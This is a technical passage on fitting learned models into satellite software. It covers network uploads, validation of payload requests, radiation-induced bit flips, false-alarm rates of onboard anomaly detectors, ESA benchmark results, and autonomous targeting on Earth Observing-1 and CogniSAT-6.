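The software on InnoCube, a German CubeSat that tested a learned attitude controller, never loads an uploaded network automatically, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). The weights, about 105 kilobytes, stay in storage as an ordinary file until an operator sends a command to load them. If loading them crashes the attitude-control software, a command to the power unit resets the module, which starts up without the new network. The satellite can hold several files, so a new network does not have to replace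 the old one.

A checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, can show that the file arrived undamaged but not that the network inside works well, so the team also tests new files on a ground copy of the satellite. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence Capabilities by Hybridizing a Neural Network on a Satellite* (Chavier, Bonham-Carter and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter routine, used to put a new version of an image classifier on OPS-SAT. The new version ran first on a development board, then on ESA's ground model of the satellite with stored images, then on the same model with its camera, and only then in orbit. Any change to the software meant starting again from the first stage.

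In orbit, the new version and a standard one gave the same label to all 100 images, but their average error scores were 0.201807 and 0.201811. The same network can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so a test that compares its output with a stored answer has to allow a small tolerance.

### One request, from model to flight computer

The message interface between payload and bus can be very narrow. *The Swift Ultra-Violet/Optical Telescope* describes an example without AI, an instrument on a NASA observatory. Five times a second, the spacecraft sends the instrument's computer a record with an identifier for the current observation, the clock time and a few yes-or-no flags, one of which warns that the instrument may be about to lose power.

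In an invented example of a request going the other way, a classifier in the payload gives an image a score of 0.91 for "flood". Ordinary code on the payload computer compares the score with a threshold of 0.8 and writes a 24-byte request for a second photograph. It contains a request number, the target's latitude and longitude, the angle by which the satellite should tilt, the time of creation, a sequence number and a checksum. The flight software then makes four checks.

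| Check | Rule (invented) | Example of a rejected message |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Exactly 24 bytes, a known request number and a matching checksum | A message cut short when the payload restarted |
| Range | Latitude from −90 to 90 degrees, longitude from −180 to 180, tilt from −30 to 30 | A tilt of 300 degrees |
| Age | Created in the last 10 seconds, with a higher sequence number than the last request | An old request that a stuck program keeps sending |
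| Permission | On the payload's list for the current mode, and no more than four per orbit | A request for a photograph during safe mode |

These checks must handle failed calculations, which can produce a special value called "not a number". Any comparison of size with that value is false, so the rule "reject if the tilt is above 30 or below −30" would let it through, while "accept only if the tilt is between −30 and 30" would stop it. The age check needs a common clock, which is one reason for the bus to send out the time, as it does on Swift.

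The permission list contains every request the payload may make, and the flight software rejects all others. The list does not include firing a thruster, changing a monitoring limit or loading software. A list of forbidden requests would be weaker because it would let through any harmful request that nobody had thought to forbid.

If the message passes, the flight software queues the photograph like any other command. Its checks establish that the message is complete, plausible, recent and permitted, but not whether there is a flood.

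### What radiation does to a network

A charged particle that passes through a chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for low orbit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ flips per bit per day. At that rate, InnoCube's 105-kilobyte network would have one flip in about six and a half years, while two gigabytes of memory would have about eight a day. The rate varies considerably between chips, and an extreme solar event can raise it in geostationary orbit to as much as one flip per hundred bits per day.

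The damage depends on which bit flips. Many onboard networks store each weight as an eight-bit whole number from −128 to 127. If the lowest bit of a weight of 3 flips, the weight becomes 2, which hardly matters. If the top bit flips, the weight becomes −125. A corrupted weight in memory affects every answer until the software reloads the network. Activations are the intermediate values in a calculation, and a corrupted one usually spoils at most one answer.

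Bit flips can also strike the control logic that sequences the calculation. When Tedeschi and colleagues injected 100,000 faults into the unprotected controller of a simulated AI chip, the faults that had a visible effect mostly produced wrong results rather than the kind of freeze a watchdog would notice. For example, a corrupted counter could end a loop early, so the chip skipped part of the work and delivered its answer as usual.

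Most bit flips caused by radiation do no visible harm. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, tested two networks that classify satellite images. They shrank each network in ten steps, to a fifth of its original channels, and at each step simulated 102,600 single flips, one per image, in the inputs, weights, biases, running totals and outputs. Fewer than 0.3% of the flips turned a correct label into a wrong one. Smaller networks were more sensitive to each flip, but this was roughly offset by their shorter running time, which left less time for radiation to cause flips.

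That low figure partly reflects an assumption that error-correcting codes protect the main memory, so the flips hit only the working copies inside the arithmetic unit. Without such protection, a flip can do much more damage. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites work in which a single flip in the highest bits of the weights could make a network's output almost random. Vinck and colleagues also warn that radiation can produce a wrong label with high confidence, even for an easy image. A gate that accepts only confident answers would let such a label through.

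### Thirty-nine birds

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a commercial board running Linux in a proton beam. The board classified images from a pool of ten everyday photographs, in blocks of 100, while the researchers recorded whether it was still running and, for 62 blocks, whether its answers were right. It had no special protection against radiation, and its main memory had no error-correcting codes.

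The beam stopped the system seven times. Two failures needed only a program restart, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended after the researchers turned off the beam and cycled the power. Twice, the system kept running but gave wrong answers. In the worse case, it classified 61 images correctly and then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten photographs showed a bird.

During those 39 answers, the program kept running and produced an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, as usual. The operating system logged no related error, the memory test before the block had passed, and the power readings were in range. A watchdog that relied on these signs would not have intervened. The run of "bird" answers ended only because the test procedure reloaded the chip after every 100 images. The next block failed to complete, so the reload may not have fixed the underlying fault.

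Two events are too few to give a useful failure rate. All nine failures occurred with a wide beam that also covered the memory chip and nearby circuits. Accumulated damage could also have contributed, because the wide-beam runs all came after the narrow-beam ones. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) also reports silent errors, finding that radiation errors in the core logic and on-chip memory of a Google AI processor appeared mainly as silently corrupted data.

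Wrong numbers are more common than wrong labels. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier neutron-beam test in which the label changed in 46 of 5,985 runs, while in another 2,886 the output numbers changed but the label stayed the same. Such changes don't affect a classifier's answer, which depends only on which score is highest, but they do affect a learned controller, because its output numbers are the command.

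### Protections, and the request that still gets through

To catch a lasting fault like the run of birds, Memon and colleagues suggest occasionally giving the network an input with a known answer. If every fiftieth image were such a test, it would have caught the fault within about 1.2 seconds. A failed test could trigger a reload of the network, then a reboot, then a power cycle. The team did not try this method, which would usually miss a bit flip that spoils a single answer.

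The chip that Tedeschi and colleagues designed targets those brief errors. In its protected mode, two halves of the chip do the same calculation at slightly different times, and the chip repeats the step if the results differ. Three copies of the controller vote on what to do next, and error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory. In simulations with 100,000 faults per scenario, these protections cut the rate of wrong results from 6.5–7.6% to 0.20–0.25%. (The unprotected rate is far higher than the one Vinck and colleagues found because it counts any wrong number in one layer's output, not just a changed label.) The chip is 15% larger than the unprotected version, and the protected mode reduces its speed by 48%. Operators could switch that mode off for work such as cloud detection, where an occasional error does little harm.

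None of this helps when the network is wrong. Even without radiation, the classifiers that Vinck and colleagues tested mislabelled about 2% to 3% of images. Two halves of a chip running the same weights will make the same mistake, and the payload's code will put it in a message with a correct checksum. In the invented example, sunlight glinting off a wet field could score 0.91 for "flood", and the request would pass all four checks. A second photograph of a field does little harm, but a learned controller's request for a wheel torque could pass the same checks and still turn a camera towards the Sun. The flight software therefore also has to check what the command would do to the satellite.

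## Learned anomaly detectors as inputs to fault handling

A learned anomaly detector usually sends the flight software a single bit, 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal, and engineers have written the response to a 1 in advance. They want such detectors to catch faults that limit checks miss, such as frozen sensors, slow drift and odd combinations of normal readings. But the detectors also raise false alarms, and whether one does more good than harm depends mostly on how many it raises and what responses each can trigger.

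### From a window of telemetry to one bit

A detector needs an expectation to compare the telemetry with. An autoencoder, the type that Capelli and colleagues built for reaction wheels, gets one by compressing a window of telemetry and rebuilding it. For a window of *L* samples from *F* channels, the anomaly score is the mean squared error

*s* = (1/*LF*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*xᵢⱼ* − *x̂ᵢⱼ*)²

where *xᵢⱼ* is sample *i* of channel *j* and *x̂ᵢⱼ* is the rebuilt value.

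Suppose a window has 16 samples from each of 16 channels, all scaled to similar ranges, and the network normally rebuilds each number with an error of about 0.01. The score is normally about 0.0001. If one motor current runs 0.2 above the rebuilt value for the whole window, the score rises to about 0.0026, and a threshold of 0.001 catches it. With 160 channels, the same fault would raise the score only to about 0.00035, and the detector would miss it.

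Other detectors forecast the next readings from recent ones and use the forecast's error as the anomaly score. A third design uses a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that outputs "fault" or "no fault" directly.

The threshold is harder to choose than the formula suggests, because normal scores change as a satellite ages. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrain their detector every month on the previous month's telemetry and move the threshold too. They take the score *u* that 98% of windows stay below, then fit a standard curve for extreme values to the 2% above it. From the curve they read off the score that only 1% of windows should exceed. In the simplest case this is

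*T* = *u* + *σ* ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ *u* + 0.69*σ*

where *σ* is the average amount by which the top scores exceed *u*. The threshold can move by at most 5% a month, so one strange month cannot shift it far.

Monthly retraining can hide a slow drift. The bearing in the earlier example, which warmed by a tenth of a degree per day, gains only 3 °C in a month. A detector retrained every month could learn each small rise as normal and never flag it, while the fixed limit would remain at 65 °C.

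### How the bit enters the rules

Airbus and its partners worked out in detail how to connect a neural network to fault handling on Astrone KI, the proposed asteroid explorer whose frozen sensors came up earlier. In *Convolutional Neural Network Design and Evaluation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2024) considered two ways of doing this with fault-handling rules that follow the ECSS standard. The rules could treat the network's output as an event, so that a single "fault" output would start the recovery at once, or as one more monitored parameter, with an expected value of 0.

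The flight software treats the network's fault flag as a monitored parameter, like a temperature or a voltage, so it needs no special provision for AI. The flag goes through the same repetition count as other parameters, and in the final design the network has to output "fault" for 27 samples in a row before anything happens. Operators can disable the check with the same command they would use for any other.

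The network detects the fault and, because it has a separate output for each of the two sensors, also isolates it to one of them. Recovery is still a stored response, such as a power cycle or a switch to a spare. Gallon and colleagues note that research in the field typically concentrates on detection and isolation.

Leaving the choice of recovery to fixed rules makes sense because a satellite has only a few possible recoveries, and engineers can test each one beforehand. A finer diagnosis often wouldn't change the choice. For example, the Astrone KI network does not report whether a sensor froze at its last value or jumped to a random one, because the recovery is the same. A model that learned to choose recoveries would also need many examples of failures and of what fixed them, and few satellites have failed often enough to provide those examples.

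### Astrone KI: frozen sensors

The two sensors are an accelerometer and an inertial measurement unit, which here measures rotation rates. The network takes both signals as input because either can be misleading alone. In straight flight, the rotation signal is flat, much like a frozen sensor's, but the accelerometer readings still change with the asteroid's local gravity. The input covers the latest 180 samples of each signal and of its rate of change, which drops to about zero when a sensor freezes.

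All the data came from an Airbus simulator. The researchers simulated flights along random straight paths over a flat asteroid surface and injected faults lasting 30 to 110 samples. For both sensors, 99% of the recoveries that the network would have triggered were justified (its precision). The network detected 95% of real faults in the accelerometer and 85% in the rotation sensor (its recall).

The recall figures somewhat overstate how well the network detects faults, because the researchers excluded real faults that it flagged too late or too intermittently to reach 27 flagged samples in a row. For a 30-sample fault, the flags would have to start by the fourth sample.

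Gallon and colleagues also compared a network of this kind with a single decision tree, a chain of at most six yes-or-no questions about whether the signal is out of range, has jumped or has stopped changing. Training set only the numerical cut-offs. On the rotation sensor, the tree had 98% precision and 75% recall, while the network had 97% and 96%. The tree's recall fell to 68% on the accelerometer, a noisier sensor it had not been trained on, and every fault it missed there was a frozen value with added noise.

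The researchers still think the tree is more likely to fly than the network, since engineers can read its rules and see why it fails. It is already close to a fixed rule, with thresholds learned from data. The network's recall is 20 to 30 points higher, but no one can predict which faults it will miss.

Missed faults matter less on Astrone KI than they might elsewhere, because the conventional rules keep running. If the network misses a frozen sensor, those rules still trigger the ordinary response, only later. The team chose frozen sensors as the test case partly for this reason. A missed fault delays the response, while a false alarm can interrupt the mission or even lead to safe mode, so the team tuned the system to favour precision over recall.

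### Which wheel is it?

A rule cannot select which of four wheels to switch off if the detector reports only that something is abnormal. Capelli and colleagues tried to extract the missing detail from the detector's own network, an autoencoder with about two million parameters that compresses each window of data into 256 numbers before rebuilding it. When a window's score exceeds the threshold, a separate calculation reduces those 256 numbers to 50 and estimates how likely the window is to belong to each of 50 clusters. A table *U*, built from known examples, then converts the cluster probabilities *d* into probabilities *p* = *Ud* for labels that people understand, such as "step" or "wheel 3". Each entry of *U* is the share of a cluster's known examples that carried a given label.

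This method needs no second neural network, so it adds little computation and nothing else opaque.

The telemetry came from the wheels of an ESA Earth-observation satellite and included 850,000 normal windows for training. Most of the faults were artificial: noise, offsets, spikes, steps and scrambled signal patterns. Detection was nearly perfect. In the worst case, an offset on a single wheel, an abnormal window scored higher than a normal one 97% of the time. But the disturbances were about as strong as the signal, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would catch the first faint signs of wear.

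The method was much worse at identifying the faulty wheel. It placed spikes and noise on the correct wheel, but for other types of fault it leaned strongly towards the first wheel, wherever the fault was. The researchers present this as a success for the method, since it exposed a bias in the autoencoder that was not visible in the detection scores. That bias would be a serious problem in a fault-handling rule. If wheel 3 developed an offset and a rule acted on the label, the satellite could switch off wheel 1, leaving it with two healthy wheels and a faulty one. For now the labels look more useful to engineers on the ground, who can compare them with the telemetry. The researchers did this for one real anomaly, and the label, roughly an offset or a step, matched the signals.

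### ESA's study: warnings weeks ahead

Early detection is most useful for wear. Brighenti and Caudepon (2024), in *AI-Based On-Board Reconfigurable FDIR and Lifetime Prediction for Constellations*, describe an ESA-funded study that took software built to monitor fleets of industrial vehicles and adapted it for use on satellites. The software is meant to run as an independent program alongside the conventional rules. It gives each component a health index from 100 to 0, identifies the most likely cause of a decline and estimates the time left before the component reaches a critical state. It is "reconfigurable" because engineers can retrain it on the ground and upload a new configuration without changing the program. When conditions differ from those in its training data, it sends a notice that it needs retraining.

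The satellite maker OHB supplied simulated data on reaction wheels, their temperature sensors and their electronics, with more than 200 orbits for each scenario. In six simulations of bearing friction rising slowly over 90 days, the software raised an alert 15 to 50 days before the bearing failed or the standard rules responded. Of its correct alerts for mechanical and electronic faults, 82.1% concerned conditions that the standard rules did not detect. It identified the type of fault correctly 99.6% of the time. Its estimates of remaining life averaged 77% accuracy, below the 80% target.

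The study reports 98.5% precision and 98.2% recall. It also reports that the software correctly recognised only 90.5% of healthy cases, which seems inconsistent with so few false alerts. The mix of test data probably explains this. Assuming every unrecognised healthy orbit produced an alert, the three figures are consistent only if the test had about six faulty orbits for each healthy one. A real satellite is healthy nearly all the time, so at 15 orbits a day, a 9.5% error rate would mean about 1.4 false alerts daily.

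### 144 false alarms for every 0.9 detections

The same problem affects much better detectors. Suppose a detector makes a decision every minute, raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal windows and catches 90% of faults, on a satellite with one real fault every 100 days. Over those 100 days it makes 60 × 24 × 100 = 144,000 decisions, nearly all of them while the satellite is healthy, so it raises about 144 false alarms and catches 0.9 real faults on average. About one alarm in 161 is real. An operator with 100 such satellites would receive about 144 false alarms a day.

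Better recall would barely change this, because even a detector that caught every fault would be right only once in 145 alarms. For real alarms to be as common as false ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 160,000 windows. Confirming a rate that low takes a great deal of normal data. The test set used by Capelli and colleagues had 120,000 windows, so a detector that good would raise, on average, less than one false alarm on it.

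The usual remedy is the repetition count. If the rule requires three flags in a row and errors are independent, the chance of a false trigger is one in a billion, as with the corrupted readings earlier. At one decision a minute, that means about one false trigger in 1,900 years. Few faults are missed as a result, provided they last long enough. If a fault lasts ten minutes and the detector has a 90% chance of flagging it each minute, it will produce three flags in a row 99.5% of the time.

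An anomaly detector's errors are rarely independent. If a window covers 16 one-minute samples and advances one sample at a time, consecutive windows share 15 samples, so one odd reading can affect 16 decisions. The network may also classify a planned manoeuvre as anomalous from start to finish.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the chance that a false flag is followed by another one, and keep the total at 144. These flags form about 144(1 − *c*) separate runs, and a fraction *c*² of the runs last for three flags or more. The number of false triggers in 100 days is therefore

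144(1 − *c*)*c*²

If errors are independent, *c* is 0.001 and the result is 0.00014, or one needless response every 1,900 years. If *c* is 0.5, the result is 18, or one every five or six days. Even then, the repetition count removes most of the false alarms.

In the Astrone KI results, some of the network's false flags lasted longer than 27 samples and would have triggered recoveries. Independent errors at any tolerable rate would essentially never produce runs that long.

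Misses can also be correlated. If the 10% of faults a detector misses are all of a kind it cannot recognise, waiting for more windows won't help it catch them.

Engineers can use a validity condition to suppress the detector during manoeuvres, but they then lose it just when a fault may be most dangerous. They could also give the network the satellite's commands as inputs, so that it can account for the manoeuvre. *AI FDIR* (Harwot, 2023), a presentation on a detector for ESA's asteroid mission Hera, lists that option but describes the development as very complex because it requires detailed knowledge of the satellite and precise timing.

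### Results on ESA's benchmark

These harmless oddities are common in real telemetry. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) presents years of data from ESA missions, with names and dates disguised, and uses two of the missions for a standard test. Engineers marked 844 events, of which 148 were anomalies and 690 were "rare nominal events" such as commanded manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. Mission 2 had 613 rare nominal events and 31 anomalies. None of the algorithms in the original test could explicitly tell the two apart, so a detector scores as correct in the main results if it flags either.

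The main score combines precision *P* and recall *R*, counted by event, in a way that gives more weight to precision:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*)

A perfect detector scores 1. The benchmark also lowers the precision of detectors that flag large stretches of normal telemetry.

The first results were poor. With all channels included, the best scores were 0.061 on Mission 1 and 0.241 on Mission 2, and several algorithms had a precision below 0.001. The best algorithm on Mission 2 was a simple statistical test based on five standard deviations, not a neural network. The algorithms did much better on small, hand-picked groups of channels.

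Four studies from 2026 show progress. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*) trained neural networks on labelled events, while Alcarria and colleagues used no labels. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*) shrank a forecasting network to fit a small satellite's computer. Allegrini and Pompei (*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*) finished third in a public contest based on Mission 1, as measured on the test data that the organisers kept hidden until the end.

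| Work | Channels | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, best baseline | All | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Kotowski and colleagues, best baseline | 6 (Mission 1) or 11 (Mission 2) | 0.786 | 0.949 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, best network for each mission | All | 0.781 | 0.279 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | All | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| Goetze and colleagues, shrunken network | 6 | 0.888 | Not tested |
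| Allegrini and Pompei | Contest data | 0.853 | Not tested |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies tested on different periods, and Nguyen and colleagues define precision without the benchmark's correction. Good results on one satellite also don't reliably predict results on another. Nguyen and colleagues' best network on Mission 1 scored 0.172 on Mission 2. Alcarria and colleagues did about equally well on both missions, but they used a different type of detector for each, chosen after a statistical analysis of the complete data, which a team with a new satellite would not yet have.

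A detector can score well and still miss many events. On Mission 1, Alcarria and colleagues' detector scored 0.700 while catching only 41% of events, because 85% of its alarms were right. Event counts also don't show how long false alarms last. On Mission 2, their detector wrongly flagged about 20% of normal samples, or nearly five hours a day. An engineer on the ground may see one long alarm and dismiss it, but an onboard rule that counts consecutive flags would act on it.

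Goetze and colleagues report the most encouraging result for onboard use. Their shrunken network needs 59 kilobytes of working memory, 97% less than the original, and 99.9% of its alarms were correct. It caught 62% of events, down from 72% before shrinking. They argue that operators generally mind false alarms more than misses, because the satellite's rules already provide basic protection. That makes sense when the fixed rules can catch what the detector misses, but it is less convincing for faults that only the detector could have caught.

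### Flight data, ground tests

The telemetry in ESA's benchmark comes from orbit, but the detectors ran on the ground, long after the events. The same is true of *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (2024), which compares 30 algorithms on recordings from ESA's experimental satellite, and of Capelli and colleagues' work on reaction wheels. Astrone KI used a simulator throughout. The software in the ESA study ran on a board with the same processor as a spacecraft computer, but the board was in a laboratory and received simulated data. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) reviews further tests, including one of a neural network on a laboratory model of a CubeSat.

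Some projects have come closer to flight. Airbus reports testing a detector on telemetry from a real constellation, including actual faults in the thermal, power and attitude-control systems. It put the detector's neural networks on hardware for an onboard computer and connected them to standard fault handling for a demonstration. fortiss' *Case study AI4FDIR* reports a proof of concept on a neuromorphic chip, a low-power type loosely modelled on the brain.

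The detector for Hera was meant to run on one core of the LEON3, a processor common in European spacecraft, without disturbing the main flight software. Harwot reported in 2023 that it used 20 kilobytes of working memory and took 75 milliseconds per decision. *Hera AI FDIR* (Malek, 2025) describes a minimal demonstration of a newer, faster version on the LEON3.

No result in this section comes from a learned detector that triggered a recovery in orbit. Data now looks like a bigger obstacle than computing power. Harwot notes that recordings of actual failures are usually missing, that each satellite's telemetry is different, and that engineers have to train the model before the satellite exists. One workaround Harwot lists is to train only on normal data and test with artificial faults, as Capelli and colleagues mostly did. Harwot also estimates that the AI makes up only a tenth of such a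 system. The rest is ordinary code that prepares the inputs, runs the network and checks its output.

### Either, both, or only a warning

When a satellite has both a conventional rule and a learned detector for the same fault, engineers have to decide what happens if only one of them detects it. The functional monitoring described earlier already supports two options. Engineers can group the two checks and set the minimum number of failed checks to one, so that either can trigger the response, or to two, so that both must detect the fault. In a third option, the learned detector only sends a warning to the ground, and the conventional rule alone triggers the response.

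Suppose the conventional rule catches half of all faults in time and triggers falsely once in 1,000 days. The learned detector catches 90% and, after the repetition count, triggers falsely 18 times in 100 days, as calculated above. The results below hold if the two miss faults independently and their false alarms almost never coincide.

| Arrangement | Faults with no automatic response | Needless responses in 100 days |
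|---|---|---|
| Either may trigger | 5% | 18.1 |
| Both must agree | 55% | Almost none |
| Learned detector only warns | 50% | 0.1 |

Letting either the learned detector or the fixed rules trigger a response misses the fewest faults, but the satellite then responds to every false alarm. If each of the 18 false alarms put the satellite into safe mode and recovery took a day, it would lose about 18% of its working time. The false alarms might be tolerable if the response were milder, such as restarting a sensor that has a spare. Astrone KI works roughly this way. Its network triggers recovery of a single sensor, and the conventional rules can still act at higher levels.

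In Allegrini and Pompei's tests, the effect of adding a detector depended heavily on its quality. Their system ran detectors on short, medium and long stretches of telemetry and raised an alarm if any detector did. In one version, adding the medium detector to the short one raised the score on the hidden data from 0.886 to 0.90. In another version, whose medium detector was much weaker, the same step cut the score from 0.887 to 0.612.

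Requiring the learned detector and the conventional rule to agree misses more faults than using the rule alone, because the detector can block a response that the rule would have started. A network that has silently failed and always outputs 0 would disable the protection completely. Engineers can avoid this by applying the requirement only to a new, earlier response and leaving the old rule in place. For example, an early wheel swap might require both a flag from the learned detector and a high motor current, while a bearing temperature above 65 °C still triggers the swap by itself.

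A warning cannot cause a needless safe mode, and 90% of the faults that the conventional rule misses in this example would reach the ground as warnings. Engineers would still have to pick them out from the 18 false warnings. Warnings also help only when there is time to act on them. A bearing that will fail in 15 to 50 days leaves plenty of time, so a warning captures most of the benefit found in ESA's study at little risk. A frozen rotation sensor on a spacecraft flying close to an asteroid may leave only seconds, and the conventional rules would have had to deal with the consequences before anyone on Earth read the warning.

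## Learned image classifiers and planners that choose what to observe

Engineers have given learned models the most freedom in the payload, mainly because mistakes there do less harm. A wrong label on a photograph usually loses only that photograph, whereas a false alarm from an anomaly detector can put a healthy satellite into safe mode for a day. Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, so a camera that photographs whatever lies below it mostly records cloud. Even a classifier that mislabels one image in twenty can increase the share of clear images.

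Photographing a new target also uses the satellite's bus, since the satellite has to turn, draw on its battery and store the image in memory. Engineers therefore tend to limit the model to choosing targets and have other software decide whether the satellite can photograph them safely.

### From one photograph to the next

In the full loop, the camera takes an image, a classifier scores it, ordinary code turns a high score into an observation request, planning software checks the request against the satellite's limits, and the flight software carries it out. Only the scoring requires a learned model.

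The hypothetical flood request from earlier passed checks on its format, range, age and permission, but the planning software still has to work out whether the satellite can take the photograph. It might predict the following:

| Limit | Rule (invented) | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Battery stays above 50% | Lowest charge 52% | Pass |
| Memory | Image fits in free storage | Needs 3 GB, 2 GB free | Fail |
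| Pointing | Camera stays at least 45 degrees from the Sun | Closest angle 70 degrees | Pass |
| Timing | Camera is steady before the target comes into view | 25 seconds to spare | Pass |

A simple gate would reject the request, but a planner can look for a way to make it fit. Sending stored images to the ground earlier would free enough memory. If the extra transmission would drain the battery to 49%, the planner could drop a less important photograph from the schedule and check all four limits again.

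Like the earlier checks, these cannot confirm that there is a flood. If the classifier mistakes a wet field for one, the satellite loses the photograph it dropped from its schedule. A classifier that often made this mistake could fill the schedule with photographs of fields without breaking the other limits, which is why the earlier example also allowed only four requests per orbit.

### Earth Observing-1

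NASA's Earth Observing-1 ran this loop in orbit for over a dozen years. The satellite had cost more than $100 million and had finished its main mission when engineers added the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software that chose what to observe. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) explain in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that the software ran on a second processor, separate from the main computer.

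Its classifiers could use only 12 of the camera's 220 spectral bands. One of them labelled pixels as snow, water, ice or land, and the software computed the ratio ice / (ice + water). If a lake went from 100 ice pixels and 900 water pixels to 600 and 400, the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, suggesting that the lake was freezing. Scientists built the early classifiers by hand after inspecting images, so these were closer to fixed rules than to learned models. The team later trained support vector machines, which learn a boundary between labelled examples, and found that they matched or outperformed the handmade classifiers.

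Requests went to a planner called CASPER, an older kind of AI that searched for a workable schedule using a model of the satellite that engineers had written. If two observations together needed more power than the satellite had, CASPER recorded a conflict and tried a change, such as moving or deleting one of them, and continued until no conflicts remained. A week's observations came to about 7,800 activities. Planning them all in detail would have taken 224 megabytes of memory, and CASPER had 32, so it worked out the details only about six hours ahead.

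The schedule then went to an executive, a program that turned each activity into commands and checked them again before sending them to the flight software. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes the safeguards at each layer.

| Layer | What it could reject |
|---|---|
| Classifier | An image with no event of interest, which then led to no follow-up request |
| Planner | A request, from the classifiers or the ground, that conflicted with predicted power, memory or other limits |
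| Executive | A command whose conditions did not hold at that moment |
| Flight software | Any command, from any source, that would endanger the satellite |

Operators could also block every command from the experiment at the software bridge between the executive and the flight software.

The layers repeated some checks on purpose. To protect the instruments from direct sunlight, the planner scheduled turns only while their covers were closed, and the executive would not start a turn if the covers were open. If the instruments still pointed near the Sun with their covers open, the flight software would put the satellite into safe mode.

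The planner, CASPER, planned hours ahead but took tens of minutes to respond, while the executive responded in seconds but mostly handled only the present. On 1 April 2004, a bug in the flight software's handling of time made the executive record a successful step in preparing an image as a failure. Two classifiers were due to use that image. CASPER removed the one due to run an hour later from the schedule. The other was due immediately, too soon for CASPER to remove it, so the executive blocked it.

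Tran and colleagues found that the most common anomalies came from mistakes in the engineers' model of the satellite. In January 2005, for example, operators switched on the radio by hand for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the radio to go from off to on but didn't allow turning on a radio that was already on. The planner therefore detected a conflict with the next scheduled contact and deleted that contact. The satellite missed the contact but was never in danger, and the team removed the unnecessary rule.

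Earth Observing-1 stopped operating in 2017. NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* credits the software with over 67,000 images and about 3 million commands. The classifiers accounted for a small part of this. According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which led the experiment, the satellite ran 1,470 science scenarios, and 257 of them produced a positive trigger. With only about 20 triggers a year, the long record is better evidence for the planner and the checks beneath it than for letting classifiers choose targets.

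### Sixty to ninety seconds

Earth Observing-1 could photograph a target again only on a later pass, when a short event might be over. With dynamic targeting, which JPL has developed, a satellite looks ahead along its path, analyses the data and points its main instrument, all in a single pass. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding clouds, hunting storms and studying plumes among the technique's uses.

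Open Cosmos built and operates CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized CubeSat with an AI payload from the Irish company Ubotica. JPL tested cloud avoidance on it from July to September 2025 and had made eight test runs by the end of August.

CogniSAT-6 orbits at an altitude of 500 kilometres. From there, a camera tilted 50 degrees forward sees a place about 90 seconds before the satellite passes over it, and a tilt of 40 degrees gives 60 seconds. The satellite has only one camera, so it has to tilt forward, take a picture and swing back within that time. Ubotica's *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence* reports that the image analysis takes under five seconds. The swing takes much longer, so the satellite starts it while the analysis is still running.

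*Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the satellite picks its target. A neural network marks the clouds in the forward image. Ordinary code then averages the cloud in each strip parallel to the satellite's path, giving one row of numbers from left to right. Suppose the row is 90, 80, 70, 20, 10, 30, 60 and 90% cloud, and the main photograph covers three strips. The code compares every group of three neighbouring strips and chooses the clearest, the fourth to sixth, which average 20%. It then uses a table that engineers computed on the ground to look up how far to roll the satellite to photograph those strips.

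The table makes a separate check on the network's choice largely unnecessary, because the code can select only a roll angle that engineers put in the table. Even if the network badly misclassifies the clouds, the likely result is one cloudy photograph. This approach suits a choice between a few known options, but a learned controller that sets wheel torques many times a minute has far too many possible outputs for engineers to list and approve in advance.

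The angles also have to allow for the Earth's rotation, which can move a target at the equator by almost 42 kilometres in 90 seconds. Without that correction, the camera would photograph the wrong place even if the classifier had correctly found a gap in the clouds. The camera records its colour bands one after another, and the steep forward view put them out of alignment, so the team switched to a classifier that needed only one band.

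With more possible targets, the satellite also needs to choose which ones to use its energy on. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) compares learned planners with several existing methods, many of them "greedy", meaning that they take the most valuable target available now. If the satellite has energy for one more observation, a greedy method may use it on an ordinary cloud a minute before a storm comes into view. The comparison also includes dynamic programming, which plans using the satellite's entire path, including places its sensors cannot yet see. Real satellites could get some of that information from weather satellites in much higher orbits, the approach taken in *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026).

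### Scheduling in orbit

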